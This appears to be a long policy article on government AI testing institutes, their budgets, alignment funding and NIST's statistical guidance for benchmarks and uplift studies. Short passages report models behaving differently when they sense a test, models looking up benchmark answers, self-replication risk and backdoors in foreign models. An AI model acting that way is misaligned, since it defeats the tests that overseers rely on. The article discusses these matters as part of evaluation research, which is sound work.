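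Metrologists are one group among several at INESIA, so their influence should be weaker there than in NIST's office. A paper INESIA published in 2026 fits this expectation. In it, INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or staff to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then to run quick tests and go deeper only if these find something. This is closer to the thinking of a security agency or a regulator, because pure measurement bodies traditionally left the use of a result to others. But one short paper is slight evidence about an institute with four members, and any sensible laboratory short of money might give the same advice.

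### How the tests spread

Several other influences led most of these governments to evaluation, if metrology did not. Private evaluators had already developed a method by the time governments hired staff. The Taskforce took on ARC Evals as a partner when its own team was eleven weeks old, and soon afterwards listed among its concerns the danger ARC Evals had tested for, that a model might replicate itself. The Taskforce's researchers had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety non-profits. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and was the institute's chief technology officer by May 2024.

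Christiano worked with both the British and American offices. He co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, and sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 before joining NIST's institute. A British ministry and an American measurement agency thus both relied on expertise he had gained elsewhere.

The companies' own policies added a practical reason to test. In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published plans that tied their safeguards to what a model could do. A company might promise, for example, stronger protection against theft for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. To keep that promise, the company needs to know whether a model can do this. A government that wants to check that the promise is being kept must either run its own test or trust the company's.

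Governments made this an international commitment at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, they agreed that safety was a shared responsibility of those who develop and deploy AI, and that they should share test results where they safely could. In Seoul the following May, governments and companies agreed to develop common thresholds for "severe risks", defined by the capabilities of models. They needed tests to apply thresholds of this kind. They were to confirm the thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025, and CFG called this an open technical problem with the same deadline for every institute.

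Ten members, the eight in the table plus Australia and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its non-binding mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) gives four priorities: sharing research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI; working towards common testing practices, perhaps with joint exercises; working towards a shared approach to interpreting test results; and helping countries at every level of development to take part. The members also said they would suggest ways to reduce the risks, but they did not make this a separate priority.

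NIST's influence on other countries came later and was on their testing methods. By 2026 the Network had replaced "safety" in its name with words about measurement, and it was basing its first guidance for outside evaluators partly on a NIST document.

The eight offices copied one another, so their choice of evaluation is weaker evidence that it was the sensible way to start than eight independent choices would be. They shared advisers, attended the same summits and used the same private evaluators. South Korea and Canada count for little as separate cases because they had joined the agreement made in Seoul before they said much about what their institutes would do.

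Singapore is more informative because its centre opened in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT and ten months before the British Taskforce. It had no metrology host, yet testing was one of its first tasks. The EU also drafted its AI law before generative AI became famous, but its evaluations serve the law. Britain is a third case because it moved before most other governments, though it borrowed from companies and their evaluators. These cases, three at most, are enough to reject the claim that only measurement agencies turn to evaluation, but it is much harder to tell whether the others tested because it was wise, because it was politically easy, or because somebody had already shown them how.

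CFG offers an argument that it was wise. It distinguishes governments that react to AI, and risk acting too late, from those that steer it towards a chosen outcome, and risk preparing for the wrong danger. CFG recommends that a government gather information first and switch to steering once it is less uncertain. Testing is the obvious first step in this plan. However, CFG does not say how much certainty is enough, and new models keep arriving, so a government following the plan could go on gathering information forever.

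### From testing models to making them safer

In addition to testing AI, Britain's institute launched a fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could receive grants of up to £1 million, along with computing credits from Amazon's cloud business worth up to £5 million in total. Private investors also offered venture capital to companies working on alignment. Canada's institute was among the original partners.

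The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. The AI Security Institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. It announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, averaging around £450,000, and planned a second round for the summer.

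OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and the other funders include Microsoft, Anthropic, charities, and Canadian and Australian public bodies. The British government has not stated its own share in these announcements. Even if it paid everything except OpenAI's part, its share would be about a third of what the institute spends in a year, and the grants may run for longer than a year. The institute accepts money from companies whose models it tests. The grants go to outside researchers, but the institute may still find it harder to publish an unwelcome result if it hopes for another £5.6 million.

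The institute also funds work on safeguards. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project for work on preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The AI Security Institute's research page now uses the heading "Evaluations & Solutions" and lists alignment and control (the oversight of AI systems that may not behave as intended) alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. Some of the institute's questions about alignment and control still concern testing, such as how reliably models behave as intended.

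Testing remains the larger part and is still growing. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not say over how many years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package to public concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. If governments test mainly because it is easier than regulating, frightening incidents should lead to binding rules. The incidents led to more testing in this budget, although rules take longer to write than a budget.

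Canada has much less to spend. Its government set aside C$50 million for the institute over five years, an average of roughly US$7 million a year. The institute and the research organisation CIFAR support alignment research through the British fund. In 2026 the institute also published advice that evaluators should state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard.

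### Host, mandate or money

The American office has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP. It has no alignment fund of its own. AP also found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments of models, which prompted questions from Congress in August 2026.

Money explains much of this difference in scale, since a fund the size of the Alignment Project would use up the American office's whole allocation for more than three years. But Canada's institute has a smaller annual budget and still contributed by joining a larger fund, so money does not explain why the American office funds no alignment research.

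The formal mandates explain little, because the British and American institutes had similar ones. In CFG's comparison, both were meant to do basic safety research as well as evaluation, and neither could regulate. The EU's AI Office had the strongest mandate, since it enforces a law, but it took longer than the other two to hire the scientists it needed. CFG doubted that an office designed for enforcement could do an institute's work. Legal power and technical ability seem to be separate, and a government has to fund both.

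Being hosted by NIST may have influenced the American institute's safety research somewhat. In 2024 CFG described that work as deepfake detection, model security, best practices and standards. These subjects suit a standards agency and would be an awkward fit for a programme to change how AI systems form their goals. The British institute's research plans of November 2023 included "novel approaches to safer AI systems", though most of the examples concerned studying models or recommending practices. The alignment fund came almost two years later, so it reflects later decisions as much as the institute's original host.

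Politics changed at the same time, which makes the effect of the host agency hard to isolate. Sunak and his Labour successors kept increasing the British budget. In the United States, the party that had created the institute lost the presidency, and Congress gave NIST's office no comparable increase. Separating the two influences would require a metrology agency's institute that had generous funding and steady political support, and none exists. The most defensible reading is that the budget limited how much the Americans could do, while NIST's traditional subjects and the politics of the time influenced how they used it.

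### Does testing crowd out safety research?

An obvious objection to all this testing is that it does not in itself make models safer. If a test shows that a model would help a terrorist, the model is just as dangerous afterwards unless somebody acts on the result. Testing also occupies people who could have worked on making models safe. The Taskforce described AI researchers as some of the hardest people in the world to hire, and those it recruited or consulted included Christiano and David Krueger, who both specialised in alignment. If there are only a few hundred such people, each one who writes tests is a real loss to work on making models safe.

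DSIT had already conceded part of this in 2023, when it wrote that evaluations alone were "not sufficient" to make advanced AI safe and might have fundamental limits, and that the institute would therefore also do safety research. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, went further when he announced the Alignment Project, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and saying that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development.

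The institute's better defence is that it makes sense for a government to do the secret work itself and pay others for the rest. Universities can study alignment if someone funds them, but they cannot test whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, because they are not allowed to know those secrets. Testing is also part of making models safe, because an engineer who adds a filter against questions about nerve gas learns whether it works only when somebody tries hard to get past it.

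This answers the objection about people better than the one about money. More than 700 applications to the Alignment Project did not receive a grant. Many may have been weak, but the institute considered 101 good enough for a full proposal and funded 60. At the average grant, funding the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, about three and a half months of the institute's budget. So Britain had more research to fund, and the government chose to spend most of the money on other things.

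On the other hand, the testing institute created the alignment fund. It had the technical staff to judge proposals and enough standing with companies and foreign governments to ask them for contributions. Without the institute, some of the £27 million might still have gone to alignment, since Anthropic and several of the charities already supported such research, but the public money probably would not have.

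The objection also depends on there being a large testing budget to redirect. Even if the American office stopped testing altogether, sixty grants of the British size would cost more than three times its annual allocation.

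## 2024 to 2026: what measurement science put into AI tests

In June 2025 NIST's AI office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which then published several documents on how to design AI tests and interpret the scores. Writing such advice costs far less than running tests, so even an office with $10 million a year can afford it. NIST's staff explain in these documents how they think a test should work, so any influence of the agency's background in measurement science should be easiest to find there.

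CAISI started from the complaint that it is unclear what many evaluations measured. Keller and colleagues follow this with 21 open questions. Eleven are about validity, including how much a score changes if someone rewords the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do) and how a tester can find out whether the model saw the questions in training. Others are when one AI system can grade another and whether a test before release predicts what happens afterwards.

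Six questions concern interpretation, such as how to state uncertainty, how to reconcile conflicting benchmark results, and what to compare a score with. For example, nobody can judge a diagnostic tool that is right 80 per cent of the time without knowing how often doctors are right. The remaining four concern measurement outside the laboratory, such as whether AI helps people carry out realistic biological research and how to tell whether a safeguard made a difference.

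The questions about uncertainty and reporting would be familiar to a metrologist. Those about validity would be more familiar to a psychologist, and those about effects on people to a medical researcher. Keller and colleagues follow NIST's tradition closely in not asking how much risk is acceptable or what should happen to a model that does badly.

### A draft guide in three stages

In January 2026 CAISI gave advice on some of these questions in a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which covers benchmarks that software runs and grades automatically. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems, and hopes they will adopt it voluntarily.

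Suppose an insurer wants a model to read claim forms. In the first stage, the insurer writes down how it will use the result and which ability it wants to measure, then picks a benchmark that fits. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, stable over time and easy to check, such as finding the date of an accident on a form. Benchmarks work less well where quality is subjective, where the right answer keeps changing, or where a person works alongside the model. The insurer should therefore not rely on one to find out whether the model writes tactful letters to bereaved people, or whether clerks notice its mistakes.

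In the second stage, the insurer designs the full procedure for questioning the model and scoring its answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists CAISI's four principles for this: comparability between models, resemblance to actual use, control of costs, and optimising the model's performance. These can conflict. Using the same prompt for every model makes comparison simple, but the prompt may work well for one model and poorly for another. Staff then write the code, run the test, keep records and look for bugs.

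The third stage is analysis and reporting. CAISI's statistical advice draws on Technical Note 1900, NIST's guide to evaluating and expressing measurement uncertainty. This is the most direct link between the AI guidance and NIST's older work. CAISI names two sources of variation that add up. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. The insurer should then share enough detail for others to check its work and claim only what it tested, such as "93 per cent of dates correct on 500 forms" rather than "understands insurance".

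The Princeton researchers liked this structure but thought CAISI paid too much attention to accuracy. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They call a model reliable if it gives the same result twice, handles a reworded request and predicts when it is likely to fail. They also wanted testers to report how serious the failures were, because an accuracy score counts a deleted database the same as a badly formatted answer.

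These ideas came from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control. An aircraft system has to meet a reliability target before it enters service, and the researchers suggested that similar thresholds could inform decisions about using AI. NIST's office started with how to measure accurately and report the results honestly, though a testing office inside an aviation regulator might well have started with reliability targets.

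### Two meanings of 70 per cent

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those. Similarly, a teacher can use a 20-word spelling test to describe how well a pupil spelled those words or how well the pupil spells in general.

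An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A model attempts each of a benchmark's 200 questions five times. It always solves 120 of them, solves 40 half the time, and never solves the other 40. Its mean accuracy is (120 + 0.5 × 40) / 200, or 70 per cent.

For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from luck in the attempts. Only the 40 half-solved questions involve luck, because the results on the others never vary. One attempt at a half-solved question has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average of five attempts has a fifth of that, 0.05. For the mean over all 200 questions:

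variance = 40 × 0.05 / 200² = 0.00005

standard error = √0.00005 ≈ 0.0071

95% interval: 1.96 × 0.0071 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points either side

For generalised accuracy, the tester also has to allow for luck in the choice of questions, because another 200 might have included more hard ones. The true success rates of the questions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance around the mean of 0.7 is:

between questions = 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.16

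Luck in the attempts adds 0.05 for a fifth of the questions, which averages 0.01 per question. Therefore:

variance = (0.16 + 0.01) / 200 = 0.00085

standard error = √0.00085 ≈ 0.029

95% interval: 1.96 × 0.029 ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points either side

The same results thus give 70 ± 1.4 per cent for these questions and 70 ± 5.7 per cent for the wider population. The calculation also shows how to spend a testing budget, if any further questions have the same mix of difficulties:

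| Design | Total attempts | Interval for the questions asked | Interval for the wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 attempt each | 200 | ± 3.1 | ± 6.4 |
| 200 questions, 5 attempts each | 1,000 | ± 1.4 | ± 5.7 |
| 200 questions, 50 attempts each | 10,000 | ± 0.4 | ± 5.6 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | ± 1.4 | ± 2.8 |

Asking each question fifty times instead of five takes ten times as many attempts and barely improves the estimate for the wider population of questions. Asking five times as many questions once each halves the interval for that estimate and takes no more attempts than asking the original questions five times. However, a tester who asks each question only once cannot tell which ones the model solves half the time, and so cannot calculate the narrower interval for the tested questions alone.

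A common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. With one attempt per question, this gives ± 6.4 points in the example. NIST's *New Report* accepts the shortcut for generalised accuracy but finds that it makes the interval for a fixed benchmark too wide, in this example about twice as wide as it should be.

The distinction can also affect the ranking of models. Suppose a second model, with similar variation in its answers, scores 74 per cent. A 4-point lead on the same 200 questions is more than chance would explain, since the interval for the difference is about 2 points either side. If each model had answered its own sample of questions from the wider population, the interval would be about 8 points either side, and the lead could easily be luck. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, because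 some of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. A company could truthfully advertise a lead on the 200 questions, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a lead across the wider population.

### What a mixed model adds

The report also recommends a tool called a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). A simple version looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + q

Here p is the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability, and q is how easy the question is compared with the average. If a is 0.85, the model has a 70 per cent chance on an average question, where q is 0. Its chance is 24 per cent on a hard question with q = −2 and 95 per cent on an easy one with q = +2. The statistician assumes that the q values follow a distribution such as a bell curve, and estimates its width from the data, rather than treating each q as a separate unknown.

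Defence testers use mixed-effects models when a weapon performs better on some days than on others. Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that these models account for the differences between days and still let testers draw conclusions beyond the few days they observed. In an AI benchmark, the same statistical models account for differences between questions and let testers draw conclusions beyond the questions in the test.

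Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and their co-authors tried the method on 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but its intervals were narrower. The added precision depends on extra assumptions. One is that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which might be a poor fit for a benchmark with a cluster of very hard questions. Statisticians can check some of these assumptions against the data, and the checks may also expose faults in the benchmark.

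GLMMs also let testers estimate how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. Either different questions are hard for models than for people, or the labels were inaccurate even for people.

Two models or tasks with the same average can also fail in different ways. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The table questions differed more from one another, but the models answered each one fairly consistently. On the logic questions, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Users can avoid the kinds of table question that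 a model gets wrong, but unpredictable mistakes in logic are harder to guard against. This difference is close to what the Princeton researchers wanted testers to report.

NIST describes GLMMs as established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. Other researchers use them too. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, uses one to measure how access to search affects models' answers, adjusting for each prompt so that easy and hard prompts do not distort the comparison. NIST used existing statistics. Its contribution was to make evaluators decide which quantity they wanted before choosing a formula, much as a metrologist specifies the measurand before choosing an instrument.

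### What the British do differently

Governments had begun to agree on such practices by early 2026. In December 2025, CAISI hosted a San Diego meeting of the international network of government AI institutes. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the members agreed on principles for reproducibility, transparency and test objectives. They did not settle how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them, or how much information to share. NIST said the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

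In July the network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It builds on CAISI's draft and follows a similar order. Under the guide, testers should define the ability they want to measure, check that the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers. They should try each question several times, keep complete logs and state the uncertainty. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating, because a model with internet access may look up the answers. The guide does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), or the interpretation of results.

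Its main addition is advice on capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, which CAISI calls "performance optimisation". The members took much of this advice from the British AI Security Institute, including a way of splitting a benchmark into three parts. Testers use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves. They use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to improve the prompt and settings, and look at the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only once, for the final score. Otherwise they might tune the prompt to suit the test questions and report a score the model could not repeat on new ones.

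The split makes the score fairer but less precise. If a tester keeps 50 of the earlier example's 200 questions for the final score, the interval for the wider population grows from 5.7 to about 11.4 points either side. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of questions could keep more of them for the final score.

The British want to know the most a model can do when someone tries hard, because a patient attacker may find a dangerous ability that a security tester missed with a clumsy prompt. Metrologists worry more about unfair comparisons and claims that go beyond the data. The difference is only one of emphasis, since CAISI included performance optimisation among its four principles.

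Statistical care is not unique to NIST. AISI, the British institute, proposes a Bayesian method, related to NIST's, for checking automatic graders, which tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers from models of their own family. AISI's staff do not work in a measurement agency, so good statisticians could probably have brought these methods to an AI office anywhere.

NIST publishes its advice differently from the British institute, which explains its methods largely in blog posts, papers and software. NIST's CAISI numbered its guide, published it as a draft and gave anyone 60 days to comment, which resembles how documentary standards are made. NIST did the same in August 2026 with AI 200-2, a draft framework for designing tailored evaluations. NIST also printed the same kind of disclaimer about commercial products under its comparison of 22 models as in its face recognition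 tests.

### How far the comparison with physics holds

NIST can define terms and state uncertainty for AI tests as it does for other measurements, but much of what physical measurement relies on has no counterpart in AI. There is no unit of AI ability, and percentages are a poor substitute. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent looks the same as one from 70 to 80, but it is about one and a half times as large on the scale of a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Even on that scale, the zero point depends on which questions the testers used, so an ability of 0.85 on one benchmark cannot be compared with 0.85 on another unless something links the two.

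There is also no calibration chain. The closest equivalent is checking automatic graders by comparing their marks with those of human experts, but the experts may disagree among themselves. NAAIMES also advises testers to compare their first results with the developer's published scores, in case a fault has weakened the model they are using. This helps catch mistakes, but it makes the developer part of the reference for testing its own product, whereas a weights inspector would not check a shop's scale against one the shopkeeper provided.

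The greatest difficulty is defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. NIST acknowledges that the way to measure part of a system can change with the context in which the system operates. A "model" can mean many things in a test. Testers must decide how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are on. The company that runs the model may use a compressed version to save money, or change it without telling users. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should remove randomness from the choice of words, because of how the provider's computers group requests.

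The standard remedy in metrology is to specify the conditions of the measurement. A tester can record the model version, the provider, the prompt and every setting so that someone else can try to repeat the test. Physicists can also correct for a change of conditions, such as the effect of a warm room on the length of a steel rod, but nobody has a similar correction for a changed prompt or a new model version. So specifying the measurand more exactly lets testers conclude less about the model that people will actually use.

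Unlike a steel rod, a model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. NAAIMES warns that this can happen even if the model never mentions the test. Running more attempts would not reveal the problem, and calculating an uncertainty interval would not account for it, since the model might behave in the same misleading way every time.

### Are these tests of the right thing?

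Social scientists have long had to measure things without units, such as intelligence or democracy, and critics of AI testing draw on their experience. In 2025 Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. They complained that AI evaluators often test for "reasoning" or "bias" without first defining these words, which have several competing meanings. In their view, a researcher should choose an explicit definition, build a test that fits it and only then interpret the scores, checking each step.

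In the same year, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found similar faults. Designers often used contested definitions or none, and only 16 per cent of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Bean and colleagues recommended, among other things, that designers define what they want to measure, avoid testing unrelated skills by accident, choose representative tasks and justify why the test measures what it is named for.

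NIST's documents address part of this criticism. AI 800-2 begins with the definition that Wallach's group found missing, and AI 800-3 covers in detail the uncertainty analysis that most of Bean's 445 benchmarks lacked. The network's guide advises testers to measure separate skills separately, justify their choice of tasks and explain how the benchmark relates to real uses, much as Bean and colleagues recommend. It also warns that automatic grading may push testers towards abilities that computers can easily score. This part of the guidance draws more on social science than on physical measurement.

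Other parts of the criticism still apply. Generalised accuracy depends on the questions being like a random sample from a wider population. A polling company can draw names from a register of voters, but there is no register of all possible science questions, and experts usually write the ones in a benchmark. The interval of 5.7 points is therefore reliable only to the extent that the 200 questions represent the rest. Even a perfect sample would not show whether the test measures the ability it is named after.

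Someone also has to choose between competing definitions of help, for example by deciding whether a model has helped a terrorist if it explains a chemical reaction found in every textbook. A broad definition makes nearly every model look dangerous, while a narrow one may leave out the help a novice needs most. The choice is partly a political judgement, and writing a definition down does not show that it is the right one.

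### A testbed and a chemistry test

The tests that NIST and its partners introduced in 2026 draw on older methods but also face newer problems. In July, NIST (2026) published the plan for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed that keeps its test data in a closed environment so that developers cannot train their models on them. A NIST division separate from the AI office runs the testbed. NIST provides the data, metrics and scoring for volunteers, much as it did under the common task method.

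The testbed has three tasks so far: controlling quantum dots (tiny electronic devices), reviewing variants in human genomes, and recognising events that matter for public safety. According to Executive Gov, all three involve models that analyse images, and NIST will accept very few additional tests and models while it refines its procedures. NIST's *AITE Overview* says NIST will post every system's results with the name of the organisation that submitted it. NIST's AI office, by contrast, has stopped publishing its assessments of models.

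AITE is good evidence that NIST's AI testing inherited methods from its earlier evaluations, since it also uses hidden data, volunteers and published scores. But its tasks involve useful work, so it does not solve the problem of testing for dangers that a company would not want found.

A chemistry benchmark called DualChem comes closer to addressing that problem. Scale AI released it in October 2026 under a February 2025 research agreement with NIST's AI office. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts compiled 600 questions about knowledge that could serve either good or harmful purposes, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, but Scale wanted realistic questions whose purpose was unclear. It kept the questions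 secret.

Scale tested about 30 of the most advanced models. They typically answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent. The models often disagreed with the experts about how risky a question was. Even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it. The researchers did not find more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected to.

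AI 800-3 helps in interpreting these numbers. If each model answered each question once, the interval for all similar questions would extend about 4 points either side of the score, so a 17-point gap between a typical model and the best ones is unlikely to be luck. The finding about refusals is more informative than the accuracy scores because it concerns how the models responded to a possible risk they had identified.

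The benchmark is weaker as a measure of uplift, the extra help that AI gives a person beyond what they could already do. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. But a novice may misunderstand a model's correct answer, lack the skill to act on it, or be able to find the same information in a library. A model that scores badly on an exam might still help a novice by explaining things patiently. To measure uplift, researchers have to study people as well as models.

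### Measuring help to people

On 24 November 2026 NIST's AI office published a draft guide to such studies, SP 2400-801, and asked for comments by 22 February (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The guide's subject follows from the questions Keller and colleagues had listed about measurement outside the laboratory.

NAAIMES defines a human uplift study as one that compares what people can do with AI and what they can do with the usual alternative, such as an internet search. In a simple version, researchers recruit people without relevant training and divide them into two groups at random. Both attempt the same safe laboratory exercise, one with an AI model and the other with only a search engine. The uplift is the difference between their success rates:

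uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

This quantity has a clear comparison and a direct connection to the danger that worries governments, so it avoids several of the objections to benchmarks. It is also expensive to measure well. Suppose 40 of 100 people succeed with AI and 30 of 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 points, but the interval is wide:

standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.067

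95% interval: 0.10 ± 0.13

The true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight hindrance to 23 points of help. The researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points. They would also have to argue that the safe exercise resembles the dangerous task, so construct validity is a problem here too.

A new model may come out before 700 people have finished the exercise, so testers have a strong reason to keep using question sets such as DualChem, which take far less time to run. A few large uplift studies could still make those quicker tests more useful by showing whether models with higher benchmark scores give people more help.

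## June 2025 to May 2026: safety dropped from the names, measurement kept

NIST wrote this guidance under an administration that had rejected its predecessor's AI policy. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 and three days later signed his own, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". No statute required the US AI Safety Institute to exist, so he could have closed it, but on 3 June his Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become CAISI and stay at NIST (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

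Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had no power to limit anyone, and Trump had already revoked the order that made companies report on their largest models.

### Two lists of tasks

In November 2023 the Department of Commerce gave the institute a short list of tasks. Under Lutnick, the department gave CAISI a longer list that only partly overlaps with the first.

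| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluate the most advanced models, for safety and trust | Evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Write guidelines on security; help industry develop voluntary standards |
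| AI-made content | Develop standards for authenticating it | – |
| Facilities | Provide places where researchers can test emerging risks and address known impacts | – |
| Partners at home | Academia, industry, government, civil society | Industry, as its main contact in government; defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Relations abroad | Align work with similar institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure American dominance of international standards |
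| Foreign models | – | Assess their capabilities and adoption; look for backdoors and foreign influence |

Under both names, the office tests advanced models, helps with voluntary standards and depends on companies' cooperation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* therefore described the office's primary role as "more or less the same". The word "demonstrable" would also have appealed to the members of both parties who complained in 2023 that other scientists could not reproduce much AI safety research.

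The largest change is in the agency's work on other countries. The institute was supposed to coordinate with allied countries' offices, while CAISI has to resist foreign rules, track which countries are ahead in AI, and search rival countries' models for backdoors, which are hidden features that would let an outsider influence or control a system.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, MacKenzie saw the "core mission" continuing under a new name. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) thought the government had kept its commitment to standards but moved the emphasis from safety to secure innovation. A month later, Carvao called the new name a pivot between "two competing visions for AI governance". They can both be right, because MacKenzie was describing the office's tasks and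 Carvao was describing its purpose.

### Why a deregulating White House wanted tests

In July 2025, the White House published a plan for winning what it called a race for AI dominance. The plan, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), included a section on building an "AI evaluations ecosystem". It asked NIST, including CAISI, to publish guidelines so that federal agencies could run their own evaluations, both for their particular missions and to comply with existing law. NIST would also help lead research on the science of measuring AI, and CAISI would bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

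In 2023 the main reason for testing had been safety. On the day Biden signed his order, the Department of Commerce said it would build the capacity to "evaluate and mitigate the risks" of AI, though it also mentioned innovation and competition. In May 2024, NIST based the institute's strategy on the principle that beneficial AI depends on safety, which in turn depends on science.

Trump's plan relied more on adoption. The White House argued that large organisations were too slow to use AI, partly because they distrusted it and lacked clear standards for managing its risks. A hospital that can see how a program performs is more likely to buy it. The plan also called for NIST to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. The safety institute's founding announcement had not mentioned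 measuring AI's benefits.

Competition was another reason for testing models. CAISI would compare American and foreign systems and research whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. The security argument had also changed. In 2023 an official would have tested an American model mainly because of what that model might do. Now the White House reasoned that American models were the most advanced, so testing them for dangers would probably show what adversaries would soon have.

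The plan still supported some safety research. It asked the defence research agency DARPA to work with CAISI on ways to control models and on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs, because the armed forces could not rely on systems they did not understand. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed this proposal and the plan's section on evaluations. In one sentence, the plan also suggested that regulators should, over time, explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. A later government could use that idea to give test results legal consequences.

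NIST also had to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

The plan's reasons were close to those of Trump's first AI order, in 2019, which had led NIST to propose more benchmarks. So NIST had been developing AI tests for other reasons before the safety rationale of 2023.

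### New names for the Network and the consortium

In December 2025 the international network of government AI institutes also dropped "safety" from its name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the change on 8 December, citing a draft document that called it a "re-focus". The British government confirmed it the next day. According to its *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members had agreed on the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at their San Diego meeting the week before.

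The UK government said the members' priorities had evolved and the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. Much as the White House had, it also linked testing to public trust, and trust to adoption. Britain became the Network's coordinator, with a role in shaping how members measure AI.

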